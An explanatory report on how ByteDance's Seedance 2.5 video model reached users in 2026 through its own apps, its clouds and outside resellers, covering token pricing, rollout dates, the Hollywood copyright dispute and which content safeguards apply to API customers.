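# How Seedance 2.5 reached users through other companies' platforms in August 2026

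## What Seedance 2.5 is and how outside companies get access to it

Seedance 2.5 is an AI model that generates videos of up to 30 seconds with sound. Users describe a scene in words and can add images, video or audio as a guide. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, developed the model and released it in its own apps on 31 July 2026. On 7 August it opened the model to outside software developers, and several other companies in China and abroad began offering it on their own websites the same day.

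Those companies send their customers' requests to ByteDance's cloud, directly or through a middleman, and pass the results back. They do not hold a copy of the model.

### What the model does

The main change from earlier models is clip length. Most video tools generated 5 to 15 seconds at a time, according to *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), a hands-on account from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Making a 30-second video meant joining several clips, and faces, lighting or camera movement tended to change at each join. Seedance 2.5 generates the full 30 seconds in one pass, with picture and sound together. ByteDance's launch post, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), demonstrates this with a singer who leaves a dressing room, walks down a backstage corridor, meets the dancers and goes on stage in one unbroken shot. Google's Gemini Omni Flash is limited to about 10 seconds,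 according to Kobsik's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (2026).

To make a longer video, the user submits a finished clip and asks for a continuation. It is unclear how many times a clip can be extended. The launch post describes "multiple rounds" of extension and videos lasting several minutes, while the project page, ByteDance's *Seedance 2.5*, offers the option to extend twice. If each extension adds at most 30 seconds, two would bring a 30-second clip to at most a minute and a half.

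References are files that the user supplies for the model to follow, such as a photograph of a character, a clip whose camera movement it should copy, or a recording of a voice. One request can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. ByteDance's demonstration of a concert used 18 images of the hall, the soloists, the orchestra, the choir and the audience. Users can also supply a "clay render", a rough 3D scene without textures that sets where people stand and how the camera moves. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company that forwards requests to the model, limits reference videos to a combined 30 seconds and audio clips to a separate combined 30 seconds, so ten video clips can average at most three seconds each.

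Users edit by timestamp. A prompt can give different instructions for each part of a clip. In one ByteDance example, green-screen footage becomes outdoor training for the first four seconds, a locker room until the tenth second and an international match until the fifteenth. Users can also specify a time range in the finished video and change a character or action within it without altering the rest.

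ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) and ByteDance Seed's technical paper *Seedance 2.0* (2026) list the limits of Seedance 2.0. The limits of Seedance 2.5 are in the launch post and in TanStack's *BytePlus*, the documentation of an open-source programming library that connects to ByteDance's cloud.

| At release | Seedance 2.0 (February 2026) | Seedance 2.5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
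| Clip length | 4 to 15 seconds | 4 to 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 30 |
| Reference videos | 3 | 10 |
| Reference audio clips | 3 | 10 |
| Resolution | 480p, 720p | 480p, 720p (API) |

Press reports often say the limit on references rose from 12 to 50, though ByteDance's separate limits for the older model add up to 15.

Reports conflict on Seedance 2.5's resolution. The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, written when ByteDance previewed the model in June, credited it with native 4K and 10-bit colour, and Vercel's *Seedance 2.5*, a sales page for developers, carries the same claim. But TanStack and Cloudflare both document a maximum of 720p, which has a ninth the pixels of 4K. The 4K claim may have begun as a mix-up, because The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*, covering the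 same preview, attributed native 4K and 10-bit colour to an update of Seedance 2.0. A separate 4K version of Seedance 2.5 followed on 23 October, as 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026) reported.

Most of what is known about Seedance 2.5's quality comes from ByteDance. The company concedes that complex motion can still look physically wrong and that scenes with several interacting subjects can be unstable. The reviewer on 凤凰网 found the model better than expected, but that judgment came a day after release and was based partly on ByteDance's demonstrations.

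### How a request travels

ByteDance does not publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run it. The reseller Apiframe has a page called *Seedance API* on Hugging Face, a site where people usually go to download models. Apiframe explains there that the page has no weights because Seedance is closed and runs remotely.

This is also why the model could appear on dozens of sites at once. To offer a similar open model, a company would have to rent or buy chips, install the model and keep it running under heavy use. To offer a closed one, it needs an account, a secret key that identifies the account, and a few lines of code that call ByteDance's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends it requests. TanStack's sample request for Seedance 2.5 is about fifteen lines long.

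Suppose a user of a video platform outside China types a prompt about a dog running through sunflowers and asks for ten seconds at 720p. The platform's server sends the prompt, length and frame size to BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business outside China, along with the model's ID (dreamina-seedance-2-5-260628) and the platform's own key. It also sends any reference files, usually as web links. Video requests go to the Asia-Pacific region wherever the platform is based, because BytePlus's European address handles only text and images, according to TanStack.

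BytePlus immediately replies with a job number, since the video takes minutes to generate. The platform's server then checks every few seconds whether the job is done. Once it is, BytePlus sends a link to the finished file. The link expires after 24 hours, so a platform that wants its users to keep their videos has to copy the file to its own storage. The user sees a progress indicator and then the clip, and may never see the name BytePlus. BytePlus bills the platform in video tokens, a unit calculated from frame size, frame rate and duration. The platform chooses how to bill the user, usually through credits or a subscription.

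Seedance 2.5 takes minutes to generate a clip, according to two companies that sell access to it. Runware's documentation, *Seedance 2.5*, shows a five-second clip that took about 2 minutes 24 seconds, and Apiframe gives a typical time of 5 minutes.

Platforms often reach BytePlus through another company, such as Vercel or Cloudflare, which forwards their requests to ByteDance. Vercel also does the repeated checking, and its customers don't need to manage credentials with ByteDance. Cloudflare marks the model "Third-party". Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* labelled the previous version "Proxied", meaning that requests are passed along. Runware returns the finished video from its own web address, so the link does not identify ByteDance. Users usually cannot tell how many companies handled a clip.

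ByteDance keeps much of the control however a request arrives. An account may have to activate the model or buy a resource pack before its requests work. ByteDance's checks on uploaded faces also seem to apply to requests made through other companies, because Cloudflare offers a setting for pictures of invented characters that face or deepfake detection would otherwise block. The setting sends them through ByteDance's library of trusted avatars.

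### Four routes to a user

ByteDance uses different brand names in China and abroad, which makes the routes harder to tell apart than they need to be.

| | In China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Apps for the public | Jimeng, Doubao | Dreamina |
| Cloud for developers | Volcano Engine | BytePlus |
| The cloud's model service | Volcano Ark | ModelArk |
| Brand on the model | Doubao | Dreamina |

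The most direct way to use Seedance 2.5 is through ByteDance's own apps. Jimeng is its creative app in China, and Dreamina is the counterpart abroad. Doubao is its AI assistant, whose paid professional version includes the video model. In all three, ByteDance runs the model and deals directly with the customer.

Developers use the two clouds instead, Volcano Engine and BytePlus, which appear to sell the same model under different brand names. The older model's ID was doubao-seedance-2-0-260128 on Volcano Engine and is dreamina-seedance-2-0-260128 on BytePlus, so only the brand differs.

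Gateways and resellers also serve developers, but they are one step further removed from ByteDance. A gateway such as Cloudflare or Vercel gives access to many companies' models under one account and one bill. A reseller such as Runware or EvoLink buys access and resells it through its own API. The two categories overlap, and EvoLink calls itself a gateway.

Creative platforms sell to people who want to make videos without using an API. They include Wizstar, AI Inspo and OiiOii AI (2026), which describes itself as an AI animation platform. These platforms may buy access from BytePlus or from a middleman. Few disclose which, though some give hints. For example, AdGreetz, a small advertising platform, refers users to BytePlus's documentation in its notice about the new model.

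ByteDance had already used this arrangement for Seedance 2.0. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed ByteDance's apps, its two clouds and outside providers such as Higgsfield as ways to access that model.

The same model can behave differently depending on how users access it. Cloudflare accepts prompts of up to 2,000 characters and Runware up to 50,000, which matters to anyone directing a 30-second scene second by second. In *Seedance 2.5 Opens to Developers August 7, With EvoLink Access*, Jessie (2026) warns developers not to assume that the API includes every control in ByteDance's apps. Jessie is EvoLink's chief operating officer and has a product to sell, but the documentation supports the warning.

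### From preview to API

ByteDance previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at a Volcano Engine conference in Beijing. The Next Web reported that some business customers were already testing it and that the public launch was due in early July.

Seedance 2.5 missed that target. On 2 July, 凤凰网's *Seedance 2.5预计6日上线体验中心，一周后开放API* (2026) predicted a first public trial on 6 July and an API one week later. On 9 July, 凤凰网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月16开放API* (2026), citing an unnamed source, moved the API to 16 July and added that customers who had guaranteed spending of 90 million (presumably yuan) would get it 48 hours early. Both dates passed without a launch. The next report, a 30 July item in DoNews' *Seedance2.5* (a list of dated headlines from a Chinese technology site), correctly predicted a release the next day and an API about a week later. It also predicted that Pika and other overseas platforms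 would be connected from the start.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026), published by the business news service Yicai at 13:33 Beijing time that day, named Jimeng and Doubao's professional version as the first places to get the model. Dreamina (2026) told users abroad the same day that it would start rolling the model out to subscribers in selected regions "in the coming week".

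Outside developers got access on 7 August, at about 14:00 in Beijing. 第一财经's *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026) carried Volcano Engine's announcement at 14:14 (06:14 UTC). Minutes later, IT之家's *字节 Seedance 2.5 视频模型 API 上线，原生支持 30 秒视频直出* (2026) named six platforms, including LibTV and TapNow, that had gone live at the same time. Both reports concern the Chinese cloud. The date for BytePlus comes from Jessie and is consistent with Vercel's listing, which gives 7 August as the release date.

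The term "August release" is correct only for the API, which opened on 7 August, a week after people in China began using the model. Companies that claim a same-day launch are counting from the API's opening. OiiOii AI issued its press release at 11:55 UTC that day, less than six hours after the first report from Beijing. The gap between model and API was longer for Seedance 2.0. ByteDance announced that model on 12 February, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) dates the full opening of its API to 14 April, two months later.

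A launch within hours is weak evidence about a seller's engineering, because launching takes little work and sellers had time to prepare. Jessie's article first went up on 23 June, the day of the preview, and EvoLink updated it on 7 August, once the model was live. Companies in the business test may have had working access for weeks.

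## What ByteDance charges for Seedance 2.5

ByteDance charges developers for Seedance 2.5 by the video token. In China the list price is 70 yuan per million tokens, or 42 yuan if the request includes a video for the model to follow or edit. Outside China, BytePlus charges $10.70 per million tokens, or $6.40 with a video input. At those rates a five-second clip at 720p with no video input costs 7.56 yuan in China and $1.16 abroad, and a 30-second clip costs 45.36 yuan or $6.93.

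These prices are needed to make sense of what other companies charge. A platform that charges less than $0.23 per second of 720p video is getting a discount from its supplier, losing money on the clip, or using a cheaper model.

### The list price

ByteDance published the Chinese price before it opened the API. Leadde's *How Much Is Seedance 2.5?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a business video tool, quoted it on 2 August. 凤凰网 repeated it on the morning of 7 August, a few hours before developers got access, and reported that it was 24 yuan higher than Seedance 2.0's price without video input and 14 yuan higher with it. TechNode (2026) and CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* both took the older rates, 46 and 28 yuan, from Volcano Engine's website in March.

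The increase was larger than rumoured. Reports on 凤凰网 on 2 July and a week later had said the price would not differ much from Seedance 2.0's.

The dollar rates come from CometAPI, a reseller that quotes BytePlus's price list, and other sellers' prices support them. The AI video company Pika lists $11.235 and $6.72 on its price page for developers, exactly 5% more than the BytePlus rates CometAPI quotes. BytePlus's rates for Seedance 2.0 are likely $7.00 and $4.30, because *How Video Token Pricing Actually Works*, a blog post by the reseller Segmind, listed those figures and Pika's rates for that model are also exactly 5% higher.

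| Price per million tokens at 720p | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, no video input | 46 yuan | 70 yuan | 52% |
| China, with video input | 28 yuan | 42 yuan | 50% |
| BytePlus, no video input | $7.00 | $10.70 | 53% |
| BytePlus, with video input | $4.30 | $6.40 | 49% |

Customers abroad seem to pay slightly more than customers in China. At the exchange rate CnTechPost used in March 2026, 6.8974 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese prices for Seedance 2.5 come to $10.15 and $6.09, and BytePlus charges about 5% more. The yuan would have had to strengthen to about 6.54 to the dollar by August for the prices to match. The gap was about the same for Seedance 2.0.

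### From tokens to a price per second

For a request without video input, the number of tokens depends only on the finished clip:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

At $10.70 per million tokens, a second of widescreen video from Seedance 2.5 costs about $0.231 at 720p and $0.103 at 480p. The model produces 24 frames a second, and a 720p frame has 921,600 pixels (1,280 by 720). Multiplying those two numbers and dividing by 1,024 gives 21,600 tokens for each second of video. A second at 480p costs less because each frame has less than half as many pixels.

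| No video input | Tokens per second | 1 second | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 9,608 | $0.103 | $0.51 | $3.08 | 3.36 yuan |
| 720p | 21,600 | $0.231 | $1.16 | $6.93 | 7.56 yuan |

According to Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, ByteDance publishes a calculator and a table of minimum charges, but no price per video in plain text. Atlas Cloud is a reseller that bills by the second, and its article presents token billing as hard to predict. But CometAPI quotes five-second examples from BytePlus, and Leadde quotes others from Volcano Engine. The formula reproduces all of them after rounding, so they are probably not invented.

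Little else affects the bill. According to Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, sound is free, text and still images add almost nothing, and changing the aspect ratio shifts the price by about 1%. Segmind also counts one extra frame per clip, so a five-second video counts as 121 frames instead of 120, which adds less than 1% to the price.

The price per second of video may have risen more than the price per token. In Volcano Engine's example for Seedance 2.0, a 15-second video used 308,880 tokens and so cost 0.95 yuan a second. Seedance 2.5 costs 1.51 yuan a second at 720p, about 60% more. The older example was probably for a slightly smaller frame, since 15 seconds at 1,280 by 720 would take 324,000 tokens.

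BytePlus charges only for videos that it generates successfully, according to CometAPI. A clip with a visual defect, such as a hand that merges into a table, still counts as a success. If a customer rejects 30 of every 100 five-second clips, each usable one costs $1.65 instead of $1.16. A platform that stops waiting for a job and submits it again may pay for both, because the first job can still be running.

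### Why adding a video usually costs more

ByteDance charges a 40% lower rate for requests with video input, but it bills for the length of the input as well as the output, so they rarely cost less than requests without video. Someone who supplies a 10-second clip and asks for a five-second video pays for 15 seconds.

Segmind explains that the input also has a minimum length for billing: two-thirds of the output's length, rounded up to a whole second. For a five-second video, the customer is charged for at least four seconds of input, even if they supplied only two.

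This explains why BytePlus lists prices from $1.244 to $4.838 for a five-second 720p clip with video input. The low price covers nine seconds at the lower rate, five of output and the minimum four of input. The high price covers 35 seconds, 30 of them input. Atlas Cloud confirms that BytePlus's lowest price is for two to four seconds of input and its highest is for 30.

| Video supplied for a 5-second clip at 720p | Seconds billed | Cost |
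|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $1.16 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 9 | $1.24 |
| 10 seconds | 15 | $2.07 |
| 30 seconds | 35 | $4.84 |

ByteDance seems to have set the rate and the minimum so that they cancel out. A customer who adds the shortest possible video pays for five-thirds of the output's length, and five-thirds of 42 yuan is 70 yuan, the rate without a video. So if Volcano Engine applies the same two-thirds rule, a customer in China can never save money by adding a video. On BytePlus the most a customer can save is about 0.3%, or two cents on a 30-second clip.

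The rule matters most for editing, one of the main selling points of Seedance 2.5. To change a character's jacket in a finished 30-second clip, the user sends the whole clip back and receives another 30 seconds. BytePlus bills all 60 seconds at the lower rate, which comes to $8.29, compared with $6.93 for generating the original. If BytePlus treats the finished part as ordinary video input, continuing a clip should be billed the same way, and a one-minute video made in two halves would cost about $15.

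Customers can save money by trimming their footage before they upload it. Lowering its resolution does not reduce the price, because Segmind charges for input at the resolution of the output. Several short reference clips cost as much as one long clip of the same total length.

### Rival models

At 720p, Seedance 2.5 costs more than twice as much per second as several competitors. Leadde collected the rates that Google, OpenAI and Runway published for their own models as of early August. The prices for Wan 3.0 and Vidu Q3, two other Chinese models, are what CometAPI charged in late August, so the makers' own rates may differ.

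| Model | Price per second |
|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Standard (Google) | $0.40 |
| Seedance 2.5 (BytePlus) | $0.231 |
| Vidu Q3 (through CometAPI) | $0.123 |
| Gen-4.5 (Runway) | $0.12 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast (Google) | $0.10 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | $0.10 |
| Wan 3.0 (through CometAPI) | $0.10 |

These prices are all for 720p video except Runway's, for which Leadde gives no resolution. Google's two rates include sound, as ByteDance's does. OpenAI had scheduled the Sora 2 API to close on 24 September, so Sora 2 was only a short-term alternative.

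Seedance 2.5 can generate scenes of up to 30 seconds without the user having to join shorter clips, and Leadde suggests that this can justify its higher price per second. But mistakes in long clips are more expensive to fix. If something goes wrong in the 28th second, regenerating a 30-second clip costs another $6.93, while a user working in five-second clips would spend $1.16 to replace the last one. Long takes are therefore a better buy for calm scenes than for fights or crowds, where ByteDance admits the model is less reliable.

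### Terms for large customers

The list price doesn't reflect any discounts ByteDance negotiates privately. The best-known claim about large customers is the July report that buyers who guaranteed 90 million in spending would get access to the API 48 hours early.

The evidence for it is weak. 凤凰网 carried the claim from AI普瑞斯, a Chinese AI news account that relied on a single insider and gave no period for the spending. If the sum is in yuan, it is roughly $13 million, which would buy about 16,500 hours of 720p video at list price. The dates are also inconsistent. Forty-eight hours before the missed date of 16 July would be 14 July, but the report gives 13 July.

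AI普瑞斯 has some value as a source, since on 7 August it correctly predicted that the API would open at about two that afternoon, as 凤凰网 reported in the morning. ByteDance may well have planned a head start for its biggest customers in July, but there is no good evidence that it gave them one in August.

### Higher resolutions

The API gained a 1080p tier by mid-September, at a higher rate per token. BytePlus's list price for it is probably $11.70 per million tokens without video input and $7.00 with it. These figures are estimated from Segmind's 1080p prices, assuming the same markup as at 480p and 720p, where Segmind charges BytePlus's list price divided by 0.95. Pika's listed prices also fit these figures after accounting for a promotion with BytePlus that ran until 16 September.

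A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so a video uses many more tokens, and the rate per token is also higher. A second costs about $0.57, five seconds $2.84 and 30 seconds just over $17. Seedance 2.5 is cheaper than Google's better model, Veo 3.1 Standard, at 720p but not at 1080p, because Veo costs $0.40 a second at both resolutions. CometAPI charged $0.20 a second for Wan 3.0 at 1080p and $0.123 for Vidu Q3, the same as at 720p.

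ByteDance introduced the 4K version much more cautiously. It first gave access to 20 studios and directors around the world, each for a particular production, according to 钛媒体's 22 October news item *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用*. 第一财经's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reported the formal announcement the next day, when only some business customers could try the model. Volcano Engine opened the API to everyone on 16 November, 凤凰网 reported.

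None of these reports gives a price. One studio in the trial told 钛媒体 that the price was lower than expected, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the studio expected.

Under the formula, a second of 4K video takes 194,400 tokens, nine times as many as 720p, and would cost roughly $2.08 at the 720p rate. ByteDance probably charges less per token for 4K, as it seems to have done with Seedance 2.0, which Pika sells at $7.35 per million tokens for 720p and $4.20 for 4K. The same reduction would bring a second of Seedance 2.5 in 4K to roughly $1.19, or $36 for a 30-second clip.

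Experimenting in 4K is expensive, so the 4K version has a draft mode that lets users try out shots at 480p and generate them in 4K only once they are satisfied. By the ordinary formula, a 480p draft uses about a twentieth as many tokens as a 4K video.

### Cheaper versions

As far as its announcements show, ByteDance has not cut the price of Seedance 2.5, but it has discounted cheaper models. On the day the API opened, Volcano Engine began a one-month sale on Seedance 2.0 mini and Seedance 2.0 fast, two smaller versions of the previous model. 凤凰网 reported that the mini version would cost as little as 0.2 yuan a second at 720p until 7 September. 钛媒体's June item *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.0 mini，API将于近期上线* gave its usual price as about 0.5 yuan. At the sale price, the mini version cost less than a seventh as much as Seedance 2.5, though it is a much weaker model.

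Volcano Engine released a cheaper version, Seedance 2.5 flash, on 12 November. It costs about 0.99 yuan a second at 720p, about 34% less than the full model, and generates video twice as fast, according to 凤凰网科技's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026). It still makes clips of up to 30 seconds, but its maximum resolution is 720p and it accepts only 10 images, five videos and five audio clips as references. 杨 (2026), in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*, describes it as the option for producing videos in bulk, and the full model as the one for more demanding work, including 1080p and 4K. The API was due on Volcano Engine's model service on 15 November. Neither report gives a BytePlus price.

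At 21,600 tokens a second, 0.99 yuan works out at 46 yuan per million tokens, the rate ByteDance set for Seedance 2.0 in March. ByteDance says flash is better overall than Seedance 2.0. If so, customers in China can now get a better model with clips twice as long for the old price, and only those who want the full version pay 50% more. The announcement also indicates that the full model's price had not changed since August, because 0.99 yuan is 34% less than 1.51 yuan, the price per second when the API opened.

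## Dreamina, the United States and the dispute with Hollywood

On 31 July 2026 ByteDance announced that Seedance 2.5 was coming to Dreamina and to CapCut, its video editor for users outside China. The rollout did not include the United States. A week later the API opened and American companies began selling the model, so most people in the US could probably first use it through an outside seller. ByteDance does not seem to have announced a US launch in either app since.

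The order was reversed for Seedance 2.0, which CapCut brought to US users on 7 April. Two days later, fal, an American company that sells access to AI models, offered it to developers worldwide. Seedance 2.0 had started a dispute between ByteDance and the Hollywood studios. They did not reach an agreement until 17 August, ten days after the Seedance 2.5 API opened.

### Where ByteDance's apps offered the model

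In a notice to users, Dreamina (2026) promised Seedance 2.5 to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The notice also introduced an image model, Dola Seedream 5.0 Pro, which was immediately available to paying subscribers in the same four regions and the United States. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5 and Dola Seedream 5.0* (2026) has the same two lists. The omission of the United States from the Seedance 2.5 list is unlikely to be an oversight, since the lists are a few paragraphs apart and otherwise identical.

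Besides the United States, the four regions leave out Canada, Australia and all of Africa, where Seedance 2.0 had been available to some CapCut users since March.

Three days later ByteDance described the release much more broadly in a press release with a Los Angeles dateline. Dreamina (2026) said the model had "officially launched worldwide" on 31 July, though it added that availability might vary by market. The notice is a better guide to availability because ByteDance wrote it for subscribers, who would soon find out if it was wrong. The press release is advertising copy that calls Dreamina "the tool of AI video generation" four times. "Worldwide" probably meant only that the model was no longer confined to China.

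It is unclear whether US users of the two apps got the model later. As Seedance 2.0 expanded to new countries, including the United States, CapCut added a dated line to its notice each time. Its notice for Seedance 2.5 has no such additions, though ByteDance may have opened the model to US accounts without announcing it.

TikTok's advertising tools are a possible exception. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5* that TikTok added the model on 3 August, four days before the API opened, but did not mention which countries got the update. If the United States was included, American advertisers had Seedance 2.5 before any outside company could sell it to them, but only for making TikTok ads.

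### What outside sellers had to compete with

Where Dreamina did offer the model, the launch price started at $0.097 per second for new subscribers who bought a qualifying annual membership, according to the press release. ByteDance does not give a resolution for that price, but it is below even BytePlus's 480p list price of $0.103, so new subscribers could pay less than companies that buy the model through the API.

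Thirty seconds of 720p video would cost a Dreamina subscriber $2.91, while a platform paying list price would owe BytePlus $6.93 before its own costs. This comparison makes Dreamina look somewhat cheaper than it is, because its "from" price presumably assumes that subscribers use everything they have paid for.

The same offer priced Seedance 2.0 from $0.066 per second, so the new model cost Dreamina's subscribers 47% more, close to the increase of about 50% in the API's token price. Dreamina also promised to match prices on "qualifying comparable plans", which suggests that ByteDance expected competition, some of which would come from companies that were paying it for the model.

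Dreamina also had features that an API customer would need to build. In its Intelligent Edit Mode, the user picks a moment in a finished video, marks the area to change and types an instruction or adds a reference image. Its Long Video Mode makes videos of up to three minutes, which is as long as six full-length clips and longer than the two extensions on ByteDance's project page would allow. Dreamina may apply a different limit, or it may join clips that it generates separately.

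In Europe and much of Asia, an outside platform therefore had to offer something besides the model, such as a better workflow or several rival models in one place. In the United States, it could sell access alone because it didn't have to compete with Dreamina's version.

### Hollywood's complaint about Seedance 2.0

ByteDance had good reason to be careful with American users. After it released Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026, people quickly used it to imitate famous actors and characters. One widely shared clip showed likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt.

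The same day, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the major Hollywood studios, called on ByteDance to stop infringing its members' copyrights, and on 20 February it sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to the MPA's *Fostering Responsible Innovation*. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the MPA had never before sent such a letter to a major AI company. Netflix, Warner Bros., Disney, Paramount and Sony had already sent their own letters, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement*.

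The MPA complained that Seedance would generate characters the studios owned, and it also objected to how the model had been trained. ByteDance had described the problem as unauthorised use of intellectual property by its users. The MPA rejected that and, in passages of the letter that ArcaMax quotes, accused ByteDance itself of training the model on the studios' films without consent and then releasing it "without guardrails". A filter can address the first complaint but not the second, because the training has already happened.

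ByteDance had planned to open the Seedance 2.0 API on 24 February, four days after the MPA's letter, but missed that date. The Decoder reported rumours that the copyright complaints were the cause, and suggested that ByteDance might be adding safeguards. According to CnTechPost, ByteDance published API prices in early March, but the model remained limited to internal use and a first group of invited companies. CnTechPost also reported that ByteDance's Japanese subsidiary was changing the service to stop users from generating characters from Disney and the Japanese series *Ultraman*.

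The evidence that copyright caused the delay is circumstantial but fairly strong. ByteDance held back the API while the studios were complaining, and later released the model abroad with new restrictions on faces and copyrighted characters.

### How Seedance 2.0 reached the United States

CapCut was the first overseas outlet. Its *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) records how the model reached CapCut's paying users, starting with seven countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The other dates in this table come from fal and CnTechPost.

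| Date in 2026 | Availability of Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Launch in China |
| Early March | API prices published, access by invitation only |
| By 25 March | CapCut in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 March | CapCut in more of Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | CapCut in parts of Europe |
| 31 March | CapCut in Japan |
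| 7 April | CapCut in the United States |
| 9 April | fal's API, for developers in any country |
| 14 April | ByteDance's API fully open |

Some outside companies offered the model before fal did, but not to American customers. No Film School, a website for filmmakers, reported in *Seedance 2.0* that several platforms had announced the model in the week before CapCut's US launch, and that all of them limited it to users outside the United States. BytePlus offered it to business customers in more than 100 countries, but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. The article is undated, but it describes a US release as uncertain, so The Decoder probably published it before 7 April.

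ByteDance most likely required the platforms to exclude the largest market for their product, since it would be a strange coincidence if several of them had decided to do so independently. If it did, the company could stop outside sellers from serving a particular country, and did so until its own app was ready there.

The gap closed within days. fal's *Seedance 2.0 API* gives 9 April as its launch date and offers access to developers "in any country". That was five days before the API became generally available, so fal must have had an earlier arrangement with ByteDance or an intermediary.

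Americans waited 54 days after the Chinese launch of Seedance 2.0 to use it in CapCut, and 56 days to buy it from fal. They waited seven days to buy Seedance 2.5 from an outside seller. OiiOii AI, for example, announced its launch from Los Angeles on the day the API opened.

Sellers could move quickly once the API opened because a launch takes little work, but that doesn't explain why ByteDance opened it so soon. By August, ByteDance already had the safeguards it lacked in February, and it had been talking to the studios for months.

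### The agreement with the studios

ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), which closely follows the official announcement, describes the memorandum as a shared framework to "maintain strong guardrails" on models such as Seedance and Seedream.

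The known obligations are vague. ByteDance is to maintain its protections, and both sides are to keep strengthening them together. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance strikes global deal with Hollywood to protect IP in generative AI* reported that the framework is meant to apply worldwide. Neither side has announced a list of required filters, a deadline or a penalty. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that outsiders cannot assess guardrails that nobody has described, and that ByteDance could quietly loosen them.

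The agreement also leaves the complaint about training unresolved. The Next Web reads the agreement, which it aptly calls a truce, mainly as an answer to the complaint about infringing videos. It notes that the agreement is not a licence, so it is not clear that the studios are being paid for films ByteDance may have used in training.

Both parties had reasons to praise the deal. MPA chief executive Charles Rivkin spoke of "meaningful guardrails", and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, called the agreement "an important framework for continued collaboration". Rivkin's comment carries more weight because the MPA had attacked ByteDance in February and gains little from excusing it. The joint announcement also credited Seedance 2.5 with advances in protecting intellectual property. American companies had been selling the model for ten days by then, and the MPA did not use the announcement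 to object.

The public statements do not make clear whether the agreement covers companies that buy the API. They name TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which runs TikTok in the United States, "among others", which could include BytePlus. Rogovin's reference to "a variety of products and platforms" is equally vague. Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* reported that the memorandum applies to all of ByteDance's AI models, which would include every copy it sells through the API. That may be correct, but it is broader than the wording Piracy Monitor reproduces.

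Neither Wizstar nor OiiOii AI signed anything with the MPA, so the memorandum can't bind them, but it can still affect their users. If ByteDance puts a copyright filter on the servers that run the model, requests from every website will pass through it. A filter in the Dreamina app would affect only Dreamina users.

The copyright dispute can explain the missing US launch in August only if ByteDance thought video was much riskier than images. The MPA's February letter also concerned an image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite, and ByteDance released that model's successor in the United States on 31 July without waiting for a signed agreement. ByteDance may still have wanted an agreement before it gave the new video model to American consumers, which is plausible because the clips that angered the studios were videos. However, this doesn't explain why there was still no announced US launch after 17 August.

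### Which safeguards reach API customers

Dreamina visibly labels its videos as AI-generated, adds an invisible watermark that software can detect, and attaches Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made that follows the C2PA industry standard. It also blocks prompts that break its rules, moderates content, lets users report videos, and uses software meant to stop people from generating copyrighted characters.

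CapCut described its protections in more detail when it introduced Seedance 2.0. It did not let users make videos from pictures or footage of real faces, and it checked finished videos before showing them. CapCut said the invisible watermark would help it identify a video even after someone had altered it or shared it elsewhere.

Not all of this applies to the API. In April, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* called it unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extended to videos made through other companies. The Decoder partly answered this for Seedance 2.0, reporting that BytePlus refused realistic human faces as source material, filtered for copyrighted content and attached C2PA records. There is less evidence for Seedance 2.5, and most of it comes from sellers' documentation.

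| Safeguard | Dreamina and CapCut | API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible AI label | Yes | Apparently optional |
| Content Credentials (C2PA) | Yes | Yes for Seedance 2.0 |
| Invisible watermark | Yes | Unclear |
| Block on real faces | Yes in CapCut for Seedance 2.0 | Yes, with exceptions for approved customers |
| Copyright filter | Yes | Yes for Seedance 2.0 |
| Check of the finished video | Yes in CapCut | Unclear |
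| Way for users to report a video | Yes | Up to the seller |

The visible label is the clearest difference. Cloudflare documents a yes-or-no "watermark" setting for Seedance 2.5, so companies using the API can apparently turn the mark off. The setting probably controls the visible label, since an invisible watermark would do little to help trace misuse if anyone could disable it.

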